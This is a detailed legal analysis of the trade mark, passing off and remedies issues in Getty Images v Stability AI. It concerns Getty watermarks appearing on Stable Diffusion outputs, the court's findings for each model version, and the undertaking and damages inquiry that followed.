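The judge's finding could still be right. A user might know that the pictures came from the web and assume that Stability had paid Getty for permission to use them. Others might never think about how licensed pictures are delivered. Getty needed only a significant proportion of users to hold the belief. But the only direct evidence about the technically skilled groups is one ambiguous message from a user whose skill and route to the model are unknown. Otherwise, the finding about those groups rests on the judge's own assessment.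 In *Interflora v Marks and Spencer* (2014), the Court of Appeal said that judges may be able to put themselves in the consumer's position without evidence when a case concerns ordinary goods and services. DreamStudio is fairly close to an ordinary service, but a model that users run with their own code is much further from one, so the judge's impression is a less reliable guide to what those users believe.

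It is also debatable whether a belief about training is a belief about the picture's origin. A licence to train on Getty's photographs would not make Getty responsible for the quality of what the model produces. However, trade mark law also covers the mistaken belief that goods come from economically linked businesses. Someone who sees Getty's name on a picture and thinks Getty licensed the training photographs believes in such a link, even if they do not think Getty made or checked the picture.

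### Licensing deals and what later users may believe

The judge made a single finding for the whole period in which people used v1.x and v2.x, even though users could reasonably believe different things at different times. After January 2023, anyone who had read about Getty's lawsuit knew that the company objected to Stability's use of its photographs. Later that year Getty launched its own image generator, developed with the chip company Nvidia and trained on Getty's licensed creative library. Users then also had a well-publicised example of a generator that used Getty's pictures with permission.

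Licensing has since become more familiar. In June 2026, Getty Images (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to bring its licensed pictures into search in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The agreement lets OpenAI display existing photographs. 24matins' *OpenAI signe avec Getty Images* (2026) pointed out the next day that it was unclear whether OpenAI could also train its models on them.

Ordinary users may not notice the distinction. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) calls the arrangement both a display agreement and a licensing deal. Some users may have seen only a headline, such as *Getty opens its archive to ChatGPT as OpenAI deal sends shares soaring* (Ingham, 2026). Someone who has read that headline and then sees Getty's name on a generated picture could easily think that the company behind the generator has a similar deal. The agreement makes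 the judge's assumption about DreamStudio users more plausible for users of similar services today, though it does not show what those users believe.

More licensing could have the opposite effect on skilled users. As they learn that licensed pictures come without watermarks and that official partners credit their sources clearly, a garbled banner will look more like a sign that no licence exists. People have also learned from lawsuits over unlicensed training that AI companies do not always ask permission. A court considering a newer model would therefore need evidence of what that model's users believed at the time, and could not simply adopt the finding about people who used Stable Diffusion in 2022.

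The problem would be different for a company that has an agreement with Getty, such as OpenAI. If ChatGPT generated a new picture with an imitation of Getty's watermark, users would be right to infer a commercial link between the two companies, but they might be wrong to think that it covered that picture. The outcome could depend on how Getty had allowed OpenAI to use the Getty name.

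## Whether the signs were identical or confusing

A watermark that users take as a sign of Getty's involvement infringes only if it is close enough to one of the registered Marks. Section 10(1) requires an identical Sign used for identical goods or services. Under section 10(2), similarity is enough, but the owner must also show a likelihood of confusion. The High Court could not compare each Mark with a single Sign, because Stable Diffusion produced a different version of the watermark every time.

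### How close is identical?

The test for identical signs comes from the European Court of Justice's 2003 decision in *LTJ Diffusion (Arthur et Félicie)*, a French dispute over the names Arthur and Arthur et Félicie. The court held that an identical sign must be "the same in all respects" as the mark, except for "differences so insignificant that they may go unnoticed by an average consumer".

Two English cases from 2004 show how small such a difference has to be. In *Reed v Reed*, Lord Justice Jacob discussed the Arthur mark, which was in a distinctive script with a dot under the first letter. He observed that a copy without the dot might still count as identical, but a copy in a noticeably different script or with a second name might be only similar. In the *WebSphere* case, the court held that "Web-Sphere" was identical to WEBSPHERE because nobody would notice the hyphen. Jacob also explained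 that courts need not be generous in finding identity, because an owner who narrowly fails to prove it can still win by proving confusion.

Four of Getty's five Marks are word marks, which cover the words in any typeface. The fifth is the logo, "gettyimages" written as one lower-case word and partly in bold, and it covers that design in any colour. A generated watermark could therefore be identical to a Mark despite having a different colour or, for the word marks, a different font. Edward Cronan, one of Stability's barristers, argued that the same did not apply to blurring and extra letters, because they add something to the Mark instead of changing its typeface. The judge broadly agreed. The court also has to consider how a word mark sounds, and an extra letter can change both its sound and its appearance.

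The watermarks in this case ranged from what the judge called a "splodge" to almost perfect imitations, so the court could not rely on a single comparison with the registered mark, as it can in most trade mark cases, where the disputed sign always looks the same. Getty accepted that the worst watermarks could not support a claim of identity, and conceded the point for a v2.1 picture of an alien landscape with a badly blurred watermark. The watermark on a picture posted on Reddit in October 2023 was little better. Cameron, a Getty witness, had called it "very reminiscent" of the real one, but the judge found the watermark obviously unclear and thought the picture itself looked wrong.

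### The four sample pictures

On 22 May 2025, less than three weeks before the trial, the court ordered that the comparison between Marks and Signs would use four pictures.

| Picture | Watermark | Version | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | iStock | v1.2 | Getty's experiments |
| "Dreaming" | iStock | Unknown | A real user |
| Barack Obama | Getty Images | v2.1 | Getty's experiments |
| Japanese temple garden | Getty Images | v2.1 | A real user |

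The spaceship picture came from a prompt containing "vector art". The model had drawn a repeating pattern of iStock watermarks behind the ships, which covered some of them. Stability argued that the watermark was an integral part of the picture because it lay between the background and the foreground. The judge did not think this would change how a user saw the name. She held that the Sign was identical to ISTOCK in appearance, sound and meaning, and did not understand Stability to be seriously suggesting otherwise. She reached the same conclusion about "Dreaming", a picture that a real user had also made with a "vector art" prompt.

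Of the two Getty Images samples, the one on the Obama picture was much clearer. It had a stray apostrophe after the final "s" and no space between the two words, but the judge thought that both differences would go unnoticed, like the hyphen in "Web-Sphere". The apostrophe was the only difference from the logo. Stability argued that users would see the garbled photographer's name underneath as part of the Sign because it was in the same banner. The judge regarded the name as part of the surroundings and would have held the Sign identical to the Marks. But the prompt for the picture was a verbatim Getty caption, a kind of prompt she had already disregarded, so she left the picture out of the comparison.

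That left the first of the two temple garden pictures, which had the clearest Getty Images watermark known to come from a real user. A faint vertical stroke appeared between the "a" and the "g" of "images". Getty called it a hardly visible shadow that might belong to the garden behind it. The judge examined the picture on her own screen and disagreed. She found that the stroke was no fainter than the other letters and that the word appeared to read "imaiges". She held that an average consumer paying moderate attention might well notice this, and that the extra letter affected how the word sounded. The Sign was therefore highly similar to the Marks but not identical.

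Stability then showed the judge six other Getty Images watermarks from pictures that users had made. Getty complained that Stability had enlarged them and taken them out of context. One was the blurred watermark from the alien landscape. The other five had obvious extra letters or, on the picture of a musician, an "m" with three arches instead of two. She found none of the six identical to the Marks.

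Jessie Bowhill, for Getty, replied that if the court looked beyond the four samples, it should look at all the pictures from Getty's experiments, which filled 101 pages. The judge refused because most of them came from unrealistic prompts. She had accepted that "news photo" was a realistic phrase, but Getty had not picked out any watermark from those prompts for comparison at trial. After reading the draft judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more pictures or let both sides make further submissions on them. She refused, saying that a trial is not a dress rehearsal. Because every watermark was different, she expected the parties to address each one they relied on.

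The judge's conclusion that no Getty Images watermark from real use was identical therefore covers only the pictures Getty put forward in time. One of the other 17 might have been identical. The choice of samples also damaged Getty's case on the early versions. Both Getty Images samples came from v2.1, so the judge had no agreed example from v1.x to compare with the Marks, although she had found that British users of v1.2 to 1.4 were shown such watermarks.

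### Old registrations and a new kind of picture

Getty also had to show that Stability's goods or services were identical to those in its registrations, which date from 2001 to 2012. Getty described Stability's goods as "synthetic image outputs" and its service as providing them. Stability accepted that these were similar to what Getty had registered but denied that they were identical. It argued that wording from those years could not cover an activity nobody had foreseen, and that reading the activity into the registrations would be hindsight.

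English law gives the words of a registration the meaning they had on the date of registration, but a later invention can still fall within that meaning. In *Reed*, Jacob gave the example of a record company's mark that covered "all goods in Class 8". The official description of that class came from the Great Exhibition of 1851 and included "philosophical instruments". In 1932 a court treated films with sound as falling within the class, although they had only just become possible. However, the court removed films from the registration because the company had not used the mark for them.

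Courts read vague descriptions of services more narrowly, confining them to the core of their possible meaning. In *SkyKick v Sky* (2024), the Supreme Court held that moving a customer's data to the cloud was not an "electronic mail service", even if the data included emails. Courts resolve any ambiguity against the owner of the mark, who chose the words.

The judge compared Getty's registered terms with each way of using the model. The table gives the main ones.

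| Registered term | Mark and date | DreamStudio and Developer Platform | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics" (class 9) | ISTOCK, 2008 | Identical | Identical |
| "digital media, digital materials, digital content, … namely images" (class 9) | GETTY IMAGES, 2012 | Identical | Identical |
| "digital imaging services" (class 41) | ISTOCK, 2009; GETTY IMAGES, 2001 and 2009 | Identical | Not identical |
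| "electronic delivery of images" over a computer network (class 38) | GETTY IMAGES, 2001 | Identical | Not identical |
| "photographs" (class 16) | GETTY IMAGES, 2001 and 2009 | Not identical | Not identical |
| "photocomposing services" (class 40) | ISTOCK, 2009 | Not identical | Not identical |
| "computerized on-line search and retrieval services for images" (class 42) | GETTY IMAGES, 2012 | Not identical | Not identical |

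Some of the goods and services in Getty's registrations predictably failed to match Stable Diffusion's. Photocomposing is a method of setting type for printing by photographing the characters on film. Search and retrieval services find existing pictures, while Stable Diffusion makes new ones. Users often ask the model for a photo, but the judge held that it does not take photographs and that people in the trade would not use the word "photographs" for its pictures. She cited an earlier judge's remark that jam is not a dessert sauce, even though people sometimes put it on a dessert.

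The finding on "illustrations and graphics" is the most secure. A flat drawing of a spaceship is a digital illustration whether a person or a program drew it. Stability conceded in writing that such pictures were "very close" to being digital illustrations, but suggested that nobody would say "I generated a digital illustration". The judge thought an average consumer might well say that.

The class 9 wording of the Getty Images Marks covers images that are downloadable "from databases or other facilities" on a computer network. Stability said that this described a stock-picture website of 2012, with a collection of pictures arranged in advance. The judge held that an AI model, though not a database, was one of these "other facilities". She added that pictures made on a home computer were covered, because the wording includes images stored on electronic media. Other terms in Getty's registrations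 required a database, and Getty failed on those, partly because it had said in its own written case that the model weights were not one.

The judge had more difficulty with "digital imaging services". Getty did not explain what the phrase meant. Stability said it meant editing and processing digital images, but produced no evidence of this. The judge decided that its core meaning also included creating "a digital representation of the visual characteristics of an object". She then described the service more broadly, as using software to help create digital images, and called Stable Diffusion a new variant of it.

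The two descriptions differ because scanning a vase creates a digital representation of a real object, while a picture of an imaginary spaceship doesn't represent any real object. If the phrase is as imprecise as the judge said, the *SkyKick* rule could support a narrower reading that covers scanners and photo editing but not image generation. That reading would not have helped Stability on the iStock Marks, because the term "illustrations and graphics" was enough for a finding of identical goods.

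Both sides gave thin arguments on a question that will matter to other owners of old registrations. Getty first identified its best terms in a letter of 28 May 2025, 12 days before the trial. The judge called Getty's treatment of the subject "extremely light touch" and criticised it for keeping terms in the case without explaining how they applied. Stability first raised many of its points in its oral closing speech.

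### The likelihood of confusion

Section 10(2) was easier for Getty to satisfy. Stability accepted that the goods and services were similar on Getty's best terms, and that the Signs had at least some similarity to the Marks. The remaining question was whether a significant proportion of users were likely to be confused.

Courts decide whether signs are likely to be confused through a "global assessment" of all the relevant factors. The average consumer sees a mark as a whole and does not analyse its details. A close resemblance between the signs can make up for less similar goods, and vice versa. Confusion is more likely when the mark is highly distinctive.

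Nearly all of these factors favoured Getty. Both sides agreed that the Marks were highly distinctive. The judge found a very high degree of similarity between them and the watermarks on the spaceships, "Dreaming" and temple garden pictures. She also found that the goods and services were identical or, if she was wrong about that, highly similar. She had already found that many users of every kind would suspect some connection with Getty, such as a licence for the training pictures. Stability accepted that the same circumstances were relevant to confusion.

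The main remaining issue was spelling. The judge had found that users might notice the extra "i" in "imaiges", but also that such faults would not alert a significant proportion of them. These findings are compatible because someone can notice a misspelling, blame it on poor drawing by the software and still believe that Getty is involved. The identity test is also based on the average consumer, while confusion among a significant proportion of users is enough under section 10(2).

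It is less clear that the judge was right to find the extra letter noticeable. She was looking for differences and had the Mark available for comparison. An ordinary user who sees a pale banner across a picture of a garden has only a memory of Getty's logo, and might easily read "images" without seeing the extra stroke. If so, Getty should also have won under section 10(1) for v2.1. But an extra letter in the middle of a word changes its spelling and perhaps its sound, which a hyphen or apostrophe does not, and the exception for unnoticed differences is narrow.

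Stability's customers saw the watermark only after they had signed up or downloaded the model. Confusion after a sale can count, as *Iconix* confirmed, but usually because other people see the product, while the buyer knows where it came from. The judge had rejected Getty's argument about such onlookers, so Getty had to rely on confusion among the users themselves. She concluded that users encountered the Sign in a realistic way when it appeared on their screens. This makes sense for an image generator because users do not know in advance what will be on each new picture.

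When Stability asked for permission to appeal, it argued that someone who discards a picture because of its watermark is not looking at the watermark as a consumer. It said a watermark serves both to make the picture unusable and to identify the owner of the rights. In her December ruling, the judge replied that there had been no evidence for this theory and that a consumer could respond to both purposes at once. Stability also argued that it was illogical for a user to see the watermark as a message about origin, but she thought this attributed too much analysis to the average consumer.

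### The outcome for each version

The table shows the result for each version and brand. For v1.x it covers only Stability's own services, because Stability was not responsible for the downloads that CompVis published. The judge made no specific finding about v1.1.

| Version | Brand | Access route | Section 10(1) | Section 10(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 and v1.3 | iStock | Developer Platform | Infringed | Infringed |
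| v1.4 | iStock | Developer Platform and DreamStudio | Infringed | Infringed |
| v1.2 to 1.4 | Getty Images | As above | Not infringed | No infringement found |
| v2.0 | Getty Images | Download, Developer Platform and DreamStudio | Not infringed | Unclear |
| v2.1 | Getty Images | Download, Developer Platform and DreamStudio | Not infringed | Infringed |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | iStock | All | Not infringed | Not infringed |
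| SD XL and v1.6 | Both | All | Not infringed | Not infringed |

Getty won under both subsections for iStock because the judge made an alternative finding. She held that the iStock watermarks were identical to the Marks or, if that was wrong, at least highly similar and likely to confuse.

Under section 10(2), the claims over the later models, SD XL and v1.6, failed because there was no evidence that any British user had been shown a watermark. The judge acknowledged that there was such evidence for v1.x, but she made no finding of infringement on the Getty Images claim for those versions because nobody had made submissions about particular watermarks from them.

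It is unclear whether the infringement finding covers v2.0, because the judgment is inconsistent. At the end of her discussion of section 10(2), the judge found that v2.1 infringed the Getty Images Mark. In the summary at the end of the judgment, she wrote that Getty had succeeded for v2.x, which includes v2.0, but added that this was based specifically on the temple garden watermark from v2.1. Commentators have repeated both accounts. The law firm CMS named only v2.1 in *Getty Images v Stability AI - Getty's narrow win in trade mark infringement claim* (2025). A later CMS article on the December hearing refers to findings of infringement for v1.x and v2.x.

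The narrower reading fits the judge's reasoning better. She did not compare any watermark from v2.0 with the Marks, and she repeatedly warned against assuming that one watermark was like another. But she had found that British users of v2.0 were shown Getty Images watermarks, and v2.1 was a further development of the same model. Which reading is right could affect the damages, because v2.0 was available on DreamStudio for more than a year.

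The iStock findings contain a similar discrepancy. In the discussion of section 10(1), the judge based infringement by v1.x on the spaceships alone, because nobody knew which version had made "Dreaming", but in the final summary she cited both pictures. The earlier passage is more accurate. The user made "Dreaming" by 28 January 2023, before SD XL and v1.6 existed, but the date does not rule out v2.x or version 1.5, which was not part of the case.

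### Can one picture stand for a whole version?

The judge stated her findings by model version because Getty needed only one infringing watermark for each version and brand. A finding against v1.4 therefore means that at least one British user was shown a watermark clear enough to infringe, not that all or even most of v1.4's watermarks were. She held that it was impossible to conclude that every watermark from the same version would infringe, and that the number of infringing watermarks shown to British users was "unknowable".

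Even this limited finding requires an inference that the judge did not spell out. CMS described the spaceships as a real-world example, but Getty's solicitor made that picture for the case. It could not itself be the infringement, and both sides treated the pictures from the experiments as evidence of what other users might receive. The reasoning therefore has three parts:

1. At least one British user of each version from v1.2 to 1.4 had received an iStock watermark after typing "vector art".
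2. The same phrase had produced a watermark identical to the Mark in Getty's test of v1.2.
3. At least one of the British users' watermarks was therefore about as clear as the one in the test.

The third part does not necessarily follow from the other two, because a user could have received an iStock watermark that was too distorted to infringe. The chance that at least one was clear enough depends on how many watermarks British users saw and how often the model produced a clear one. If one watermark in ten was clear enough, and each was independent of the others, the chance for *n* watermarks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This passes 50%, the civil standard of proof, at seven watermarks, and 95% at 29. If half of all watermarks were clear enough, two would give a 75% chance.

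On these assumptions, Getty did not need many watermarks, so the finding is plausible for v1.4, which had many DreamStudio users. The finding is weaker for v1.2 and v1.3, where there was less evidence of use. The sample picture came from v1.2. Getty's tests of v1.3 and v1.4 also produced an iStock watermark from a "vector art" prompt, but Getty did not choose either picture for the comparison.

The finding for v2.1 has a more direct basis, because a real user had made the temple garden picture with an ordinary prompt. This user was not known to be in Britain, so the judge still had to infer that a British user had seen something equally clear. Among the other v2.1 watermarks, the one on the alien landscape was too blurred to rely on. The musician's had a malformed "m", but the judge thought many users would not be alerted by it.

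Finnegan suggests that where a model's outputs vary, the evidence may need to address each one individually. That is practical for four pictures but not for thousands. A random sample would be a better way to judge a version of the model, because the court could compare each watermark in the sample with the Mark and estimate what share infringed. Getty's four examples could not support such an estimate because they were chosen to show that clear watermarks existed.

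Getty could have strengthened its iStock case, even without a random sample, by including the factory picture posted on Reddit in August 2022 among its samples. The picture had a clear iStock watermark and came from a real user and a known family of models, v1.x. Neither iStock sample had both of those features, because one came from a solicitor's test and the other from an unknown version. The factory picture would have let the judge compare the Mark with a watermark from actual use of v1.x.

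## Whether the watermarks harmed Getty's reputation

The High Court dismissed Getty's entire claim under section 10(3), which protects a trade mark's reputation and does not require confusion. Getty won in part under sections 10(1) and 10(2).

By this stage of the judgment, only one of the section's nine conditions was still in dispute. Getty had to show at least one of three injuries: dilution, tarnishment or free-riding. Stability admitted that the Marks had a reputation. It did not contest that a watermark would bring them to mind, which lawyers call a link, and it did not claim "due cause", meaning a good reason for the use. The judge had already dealt with the other conditions.

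### A change in economic behaviour

In *Intel v CPM* (2008), a case about dilution, the European Court of Justice held that an owner must show that use of the sign has changed consumers' economic behaviour, or is seriously likely to. These consumers are the people who buy the kind of goods or services that the mark covers. An example would be a picture editor who licensed fewer photographs because Getty's name no longer stood out.

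Stability argued that all three injuries require evidence of changed behaviour, as Lord Justice Arnold had said of infringement under section 10(3) in *Thatchers v Aldi* (2025). By the end of the trial Getty no longer seriously disputed this, but stressed that a court may infer the change from the circumstances. The judge agreed.

The judge had accepted this kind of reasoning in *Lidl v Tesco* (2023), where shoppers took Tesco's discount signs to mean that it was matching Lidl's prices. Lidl had responded with corrective advertising, which helped to show that the signs were affecting its trade. Getty could have offered similar evidence, such as a survey of picture buyers or a fall in licence sales among people who had seen generated watermarks, but she found "not a scrap of evidence" that the models' users had changed their behaviour.

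In its written case, Getty alleged a change in behaviour only for dilution. Stability said the claims for the other two injuries should fail for that reason alone. The judge thought Getty should have addressed the point in writing, but she was reluctant to decide the claim on that basis. Stability had not objected in its Defence and had been able to question Getty's witnesses, so she considered all three injuries.

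### Dilution

Getty alleged that people who would normally pay for a licence would start using Stable Diffusion to make similar pictures without one. The judge called this "pure supposition". She had no evidence that users copied Getty's captions to get its pictures. A "crafty consumer" who went to that effort would end up with another watermarked picture, probably a distorted version of the original. They would also know that the watermark had appeared because they were trying to reproduce Getty's content.

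Another problem with this argument is that Stability's use of the sign would not be the cause of Getty's lost sales, even if those losses were serious. Customers who leave Getty for a cheaper image generator do so to save money, and would leave just as readily if the model never drew a watermark.

In closing, Getty argued instead that a continuing "proliferation" of watermarked pictures would inevitably weaken the Marks. The judge saw no basis for expecting that proliferation. She had dismissed the claims over SD XL and v1.6, and Getty made no allegations about later models such as SD3.0 and SD3.5. She said the last known iStock watermark from real use dated from January 2023, and the last known Getty Images watermark from March 2023.

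Getty had a better argument about past use. The Marks were well known and highly distinctive, so a clear watermark would bring them strongly to mind. The judge said this might go a long way towards proving dilution in a conventional case. But she had found only three watermarks similar to the Marks and could not tell how many others British users had seen. One infringing picture had been enough under sections 10(1) and 10(2), but it was not enough to prove that the Marks had become less distinctive.

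A rough comparison suggests that this claim might have failed even with a count of the watermarks. Stability's test of v1.4 was consistent with a watermark rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, the first 170 million pictures from DreamStudio would have included about 510,000 watermarks worldwide. Getty's websites had 145 million visitors a quarter, and every picture there has the genuine watermark. The imitations, many of them illegible, would have been few compared with the number of times people saw the real one.

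### Pornographic and violent pictures

Getty focused mainly on tarnishment, arguing that Stable Diffusion could produce pornography, violent imagery and propaganda, and that Getty's name on such pictures would damage its reputation. The judge immediately dismissed this argument for the iStock Marks because there was no example of an iStock watermark on such a picture.

The experts agreed that LAION-5B contained pornographic and violent images and that a model trained on them could produce similar ones. For v2.0, Stability had removed pictures that LAION's detector marked as unsafe. LAION reported that the detector was 96% accurate and labelled 2.9% of the dataset unsafe. That accuracy is weak evidence that the detector caught the unsafe pictures, because if about 3% were unsafe, a detector that passed every picture would be right 97% of the time.

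Hodesdon, a Stability engineer, called the filters on the company's own services "pretty robust" and knew of no user who had complained of receiving an unsafe picture. But in April 2024 a professor warned the company that people could easily get around the filters. In the internal chat that followed, one participant worried that two colleagues had produced unsafe content on DreamStudio "in like two seconds". Users who downloaded the model could remove the safeguards altogether.

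Getty's only examples of the two problems together came from its own experiments. Its solicitor, Varty, had asked for pictures of a famous American pop singer at an awards ceremony, adding the words "news photo". Nineteen of the results, from v1.2, v1.4 and v2.1, showed her partly undressed and had Getty Images watermarks. Stability replied that the parties had generated at least 1,000 pictures of the singer during the litigation and that only these 19 had watermarks. A rate of nearly 2% would not be negligible if ordinary users typed such prompts, but nobody showed that they did. None of the 19 came from DreamStudio or the Developer Platform, where Stability's filters applied.

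Getty argued that since the model produced both pornography and watermarks, it had probably produced them in the same picture. Whether that follows depends on how often each occurred. Suppose one picture in 1,000 was pornographic by accident, one in 100,000 had a watermark, and the two were unrelated. Then one picture in 100 million would have both, which is one or two of DreamStudio's first 170 million pictures worldwide.

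Stanley, Getty's marketing witness, had recently learned that Getty's websites included revealing photographs of the singer. If the model had trained on them, her name could have made both nudity and a watermark more likely. The judge thought this might explain the 19 pictures, but she had no evidence that it did. She also could not tell whether other celebrities' names would give similar results.

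The judge accepted that a real user of v2.1 could have received such a picture by typing "news photo" and a singer's name, but she did not find that anyone had. She expected people who got shocking pictures from innocent prompts to complain, even though most users discard an ordinary picture with a watermark. There was no such complaint on social media or in Getty's customer messages. There was no mention of one in Stability's internal chats either, although staff had tested the model extensively for pornography.

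People who deliberately got around the filters were more likely to receive pornography, but they would not think that Getty had approved it. Stability's counsel said they would see any watermark as "an artefact associated with their own peccadillos". Getty had even less evidence for violence and propaganda. It relied on the model cards and the picture of Donald Trump in jail, which came from version 1.5 and so fell outside the case.

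Stanley said that even one pornographic picture from a real user could have been a problem for the brand, but that he was describing the severity of the risk, not its probability. The judge found this too theoretical. She added that watermarks on pornography that British users had generated by accident would have been "good and persuasive evidence" of tarnishment. A complaint from one such user would therefore have helped Getty more than further examples from its solicitors.

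### The allegation about child sexual abuse material

Just before the trial, Getty tried to extend this part of its case to child sexual abuse material. The dispute was about whether Getty had included this allegation in its statements of case, the formal documents in which each side sets out the case the other has to answer. The court did not decide whether the allegation was true.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
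|---|---|
| 30 April | At a preparatory hearing, Stability asks for specific examples of the pornographic pictures, and the judge agrees that Getty should identify them. |
| 6 May | Getty adds the pictures of the singer to its written case. |
| 30 May | Getty refers to child sexual abuse material in its written opening argument. |
| 6 June | Stability's solicitors object. |
| 9 June | On the first day of trial, the judge rules that the allegation is not part of Getty's case. |
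| 11 June | The judge refuses Getty permission to add it. |
| 12 June | Getty files an appeal against the ruling of 9 June. |
| 16 June | The Court of Appeal dismisses the appeal. |

Getty's statement of case referred to "pornography, violent imagery, and propaganda". The judge did not think these words obviously covered criminal material. She held that a party must state such a serious allegation expressly so that its opponent can prepare an answer. Getty replied that it was not accusing Stability of a crime, only of building a system that others could misuse.

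Two days later, Getty asked to amend its case to include the allegation. *Getty vs. Stability heads to UK Court of Appeal* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the judge refused and warned about limited court resources. According to World IP Review's *Getty v Stability AI trial stalls over disturbing images issue* (2025), Getty had accused Stability of trying to avoid a "PR disaster", while Stability accused Getty's lawyers of cherry-picking the model's outputs.

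The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge about the wording but reached the same result. Lord Justice Arnold held that "pornography", read alone, was broad enough to include illegal material. But Getty had then agreed to identify its examples, and these were of a different kind. In his view, the May 2025 amendment had narrowed the allegation. Lord Justice Males agreed, and noted that nobody had asked for directions for handling illegal images at the trial, which the parties would have needed if the allegation had been part of the case. This ended the matter because Getty had not appealed against the refusal of permission to amend.

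Mishcon de Reya's *Round 1 in titanic AI battle goes to Stability AI* (2025) found both sides' positions understandable. A company will naturally object to such material bearing anything like its trade mark, but the company accused of producing it needs a fair chance to test the claim. The law on creating these images would also have made the claim difficult to test. Getty had to pay Stability's costs of the appeal.

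The exclusion probably did not change the outcome. Getty had not relied on any example of such an image, with or without a watermark, and its tarnishment claim over legal pornography failed for lack of examples from real use.

### Fake photographs and poor quality

Getty also said that its watermark guarantees that a photograph is genuine, and that fake pictures with the same watermark would destroy that guarantee. Cameron, its director of legal risk, explained that customers for news pictures need to know that nobody has manipulated the images. The judge found no evidence that anyone had used the models to make fake photographs and spread misinformation.

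A convincing fake with a clear watermark could probably do Getty the most harm, because a newspaper or its readers might take it for news. But the person who generated it would know it was fake. The harm would come from misleading people who saw it later, and the judge had already rejected Getty's attempt to include such onlookers in the case.

Getty also made an argument about distorted versions of its photographers' work. In its written case, the argument depended on the model having copied particular photographs, and Getty had abandoned the copyright claim about such copies. In closing, it relied more generally on the poor quality of the model's pictures. Stanley said that badly made pictures would damage Getty's reputation if people thought they came from the company. The judge accepted that this was a real concern and looked at two pictures that v1.2 had made from the prompts "news photo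 of MTV VMAs" and "Obama, news photo". Both were distorted, and each had two badly garbled watermarks.

Getty's argument was difficult because a picture had to look good enough for people to connect it with Getty, but bad enough to harm Getty's reputation. The worse the picture and its watermark, the less likely anyone was to make the connection. The judge accepted that v1.x and v2.x might produce pictures between these extremes, and that a tarnishment claim might have been possible if real users had received them. But she could not say how often that had happened, and Getty had not made a timely request for findings about particular pictures. She again found no basis for deducing a change in consumers' behaviour.

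### Unfair advantage

Free-riding does not require harm to the Mark. In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), the European Court of Justice described it as exploitation "on the coat-tails" of a well-known mark, as when the seller of a cheap perfume uses the image of an expensive one. English courts are most likely to find free-riding where the defendant meant to benefit, but they can also find it where the benefit was unintended.

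Getty alleged that Stability had taken advantage of its investment in the Marks, either deliberately or in effect, but gave no details. The judge saw no sign that Stability had intended to do so. A watermark makes a picture unsuitable for use, and Stability had tried to filter watermarked pictures out of the training data for v2.x. Its staff had known about the watermarks before the first public release, but that did not mean Stability hoped to profit from them. She also found it hard to see how Stability could benefit from Getty's reputation through pictures that users did not want.

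Stability might still have gained from Getty's good name, even if nobody wanted a watermark. The judge had found that many users would think Getty had licensed the training pictures or had some other connection with Stability. That belief might reassure them that the service was legitimate, even if they threw away the picture that prompted it. But Getty had no evidence that anyone had bought more credits or kept using the model for this reason. Users also saw the watermark only after choosing the product, so it could not have attracted them.

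Stability benefited from training on Getty's photographs, but that advantage came from the content of the pictures and would have been much the same without the watermarks. It was a matter for the copyright claims.

### Passing off

Getty relied on the same evidence for passing off. Stability denied any misrepresentation and, according to CMS, argued that users would have read its terms and would know that the watermarks came from the training data. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, reports that Stability also denied any damage to Getty's goodwill. The judge had rejected similar arguments about users' understanding on the trade mark claim. Getty might have found damage harder to prove, since it had not shown any change in customers' behaviour.

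The judge's doubt about confusion that arises only after sign-up or download was a further obstacle for Getty. She noted one exception in earlier cases, where a buyer acquires goods to deceive someone else and the trader intentionally profits from this. A user who deletes an unwanted picture does not fit that exception.

Getty had not addressed this issue at trial, and neither side took up the judge's offer of further submissions on her draft judgment. Stability said that the court should not hear more argument after the trial had ended. The claim therefore remained undecided.

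### Did the court ask for too much proof?

Smee and Carter (2025) argue in *Getty Images' copyright not infringed by Stability AI* that Britain needs new legislation because the present law does not adequately support either AI developers or creators. Their criticism concerns the judgment as a whole, but the section 10(3) claim gives it some support. A trade mark owner can usually find the disputed sign in shops or advertisements and show the court how widely it appears. A generated watermark looks different each time and appears on a private screen, often in an image the user soon deletes. The owner may never learn how many were generated, although the developer may have records.

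Getty had chosen not to ask for the DreamStudio pictures. A sample of them might also have shown whether any pornographic ones had watermarks. Getty could have surveyed its own customers for evidence of changed behaviour without relying on Stability.

The judge relied largely on her own impression to find that users would be confused, but as with SD XL and v1.6, her impression could not replace evidence of what had happened. She therefore refused to infer that the Marks had suffered harm, though this may seem inconsistent with her finding on confusion. To find dilution, she needed some idea of how many people had seen a watermarked picture and what they did afterwards. A single picture might have been enough for tarnishment if it had reached the public, but Getty could not show that any real user had received one.

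## The court order, the appeals and the American claim

The trade mark win gave Getty a promise about models that Stability had already withdrawn, a right to damages of unknown size and a reduction in its legal bill. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith settled these terms at a hearing on 16 and 17 December 2025, six weeks after her judgment. By then Getty was also pursuing Stability in California over the same watermarks.

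### The undertaking and the damages inquiry

A trade mark owner who wins in England normally asks for an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement. Stability instead gave a voluntary undertaking, a promise to the court that can be enforced in much the same way. According to the High Court's costs ruling, Stability may no longer host or distribute v1.x and v2.x, or make them available for use or download on any platform. Getty pointed out that Stability had never offered this before.

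Stability had already retired all these versions, so the promise had little effect on it. The promise binds only Stability, so people who downloaded the files earlier can keep using them. CMS describes a broader undertaking not to infringe Getty's trade marks in future. If the judge's narrower description is complete, Getty would have to bring a new claim over a watermark from a newer Stability model.

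Getty wanted the order to include a penal notice, a warning that anyone who disobeys may face prison, a fine or the seizure of assets. It argued that the notice would deter Stability and third parties. The judge refused because Stability knew what it had promised and Getty had no evidence about who the third parties were. Since the models were no longer in use, she also thought a penal notice would be "unnecessarily inflammatory".

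Stability also agreed to an inquiry into damages, a separate stage at which the court works out how much the infringement cost Getty. At the December hearing, Stability said Getty had not explained how it would calculate its loss. Getty disputed this and expected to receive some money. The judge expressed no view because the trial had dealt only with liability.

Getty may find it hard to prove that it is owed a large sum. It had no evidence at trial that any customer had changed their behaviour because of a generated watermark, so lost sales would be hard to prove. English courts can instead award a reasonable fee for the use of a mark. That fee would probably depend on how much the mark was used, and the judge had called the number of infringing watermarks "unknowable". The DreamStudio pictures that Getty declined to examine before trial could become relevant again. No award has been publicly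 reported.

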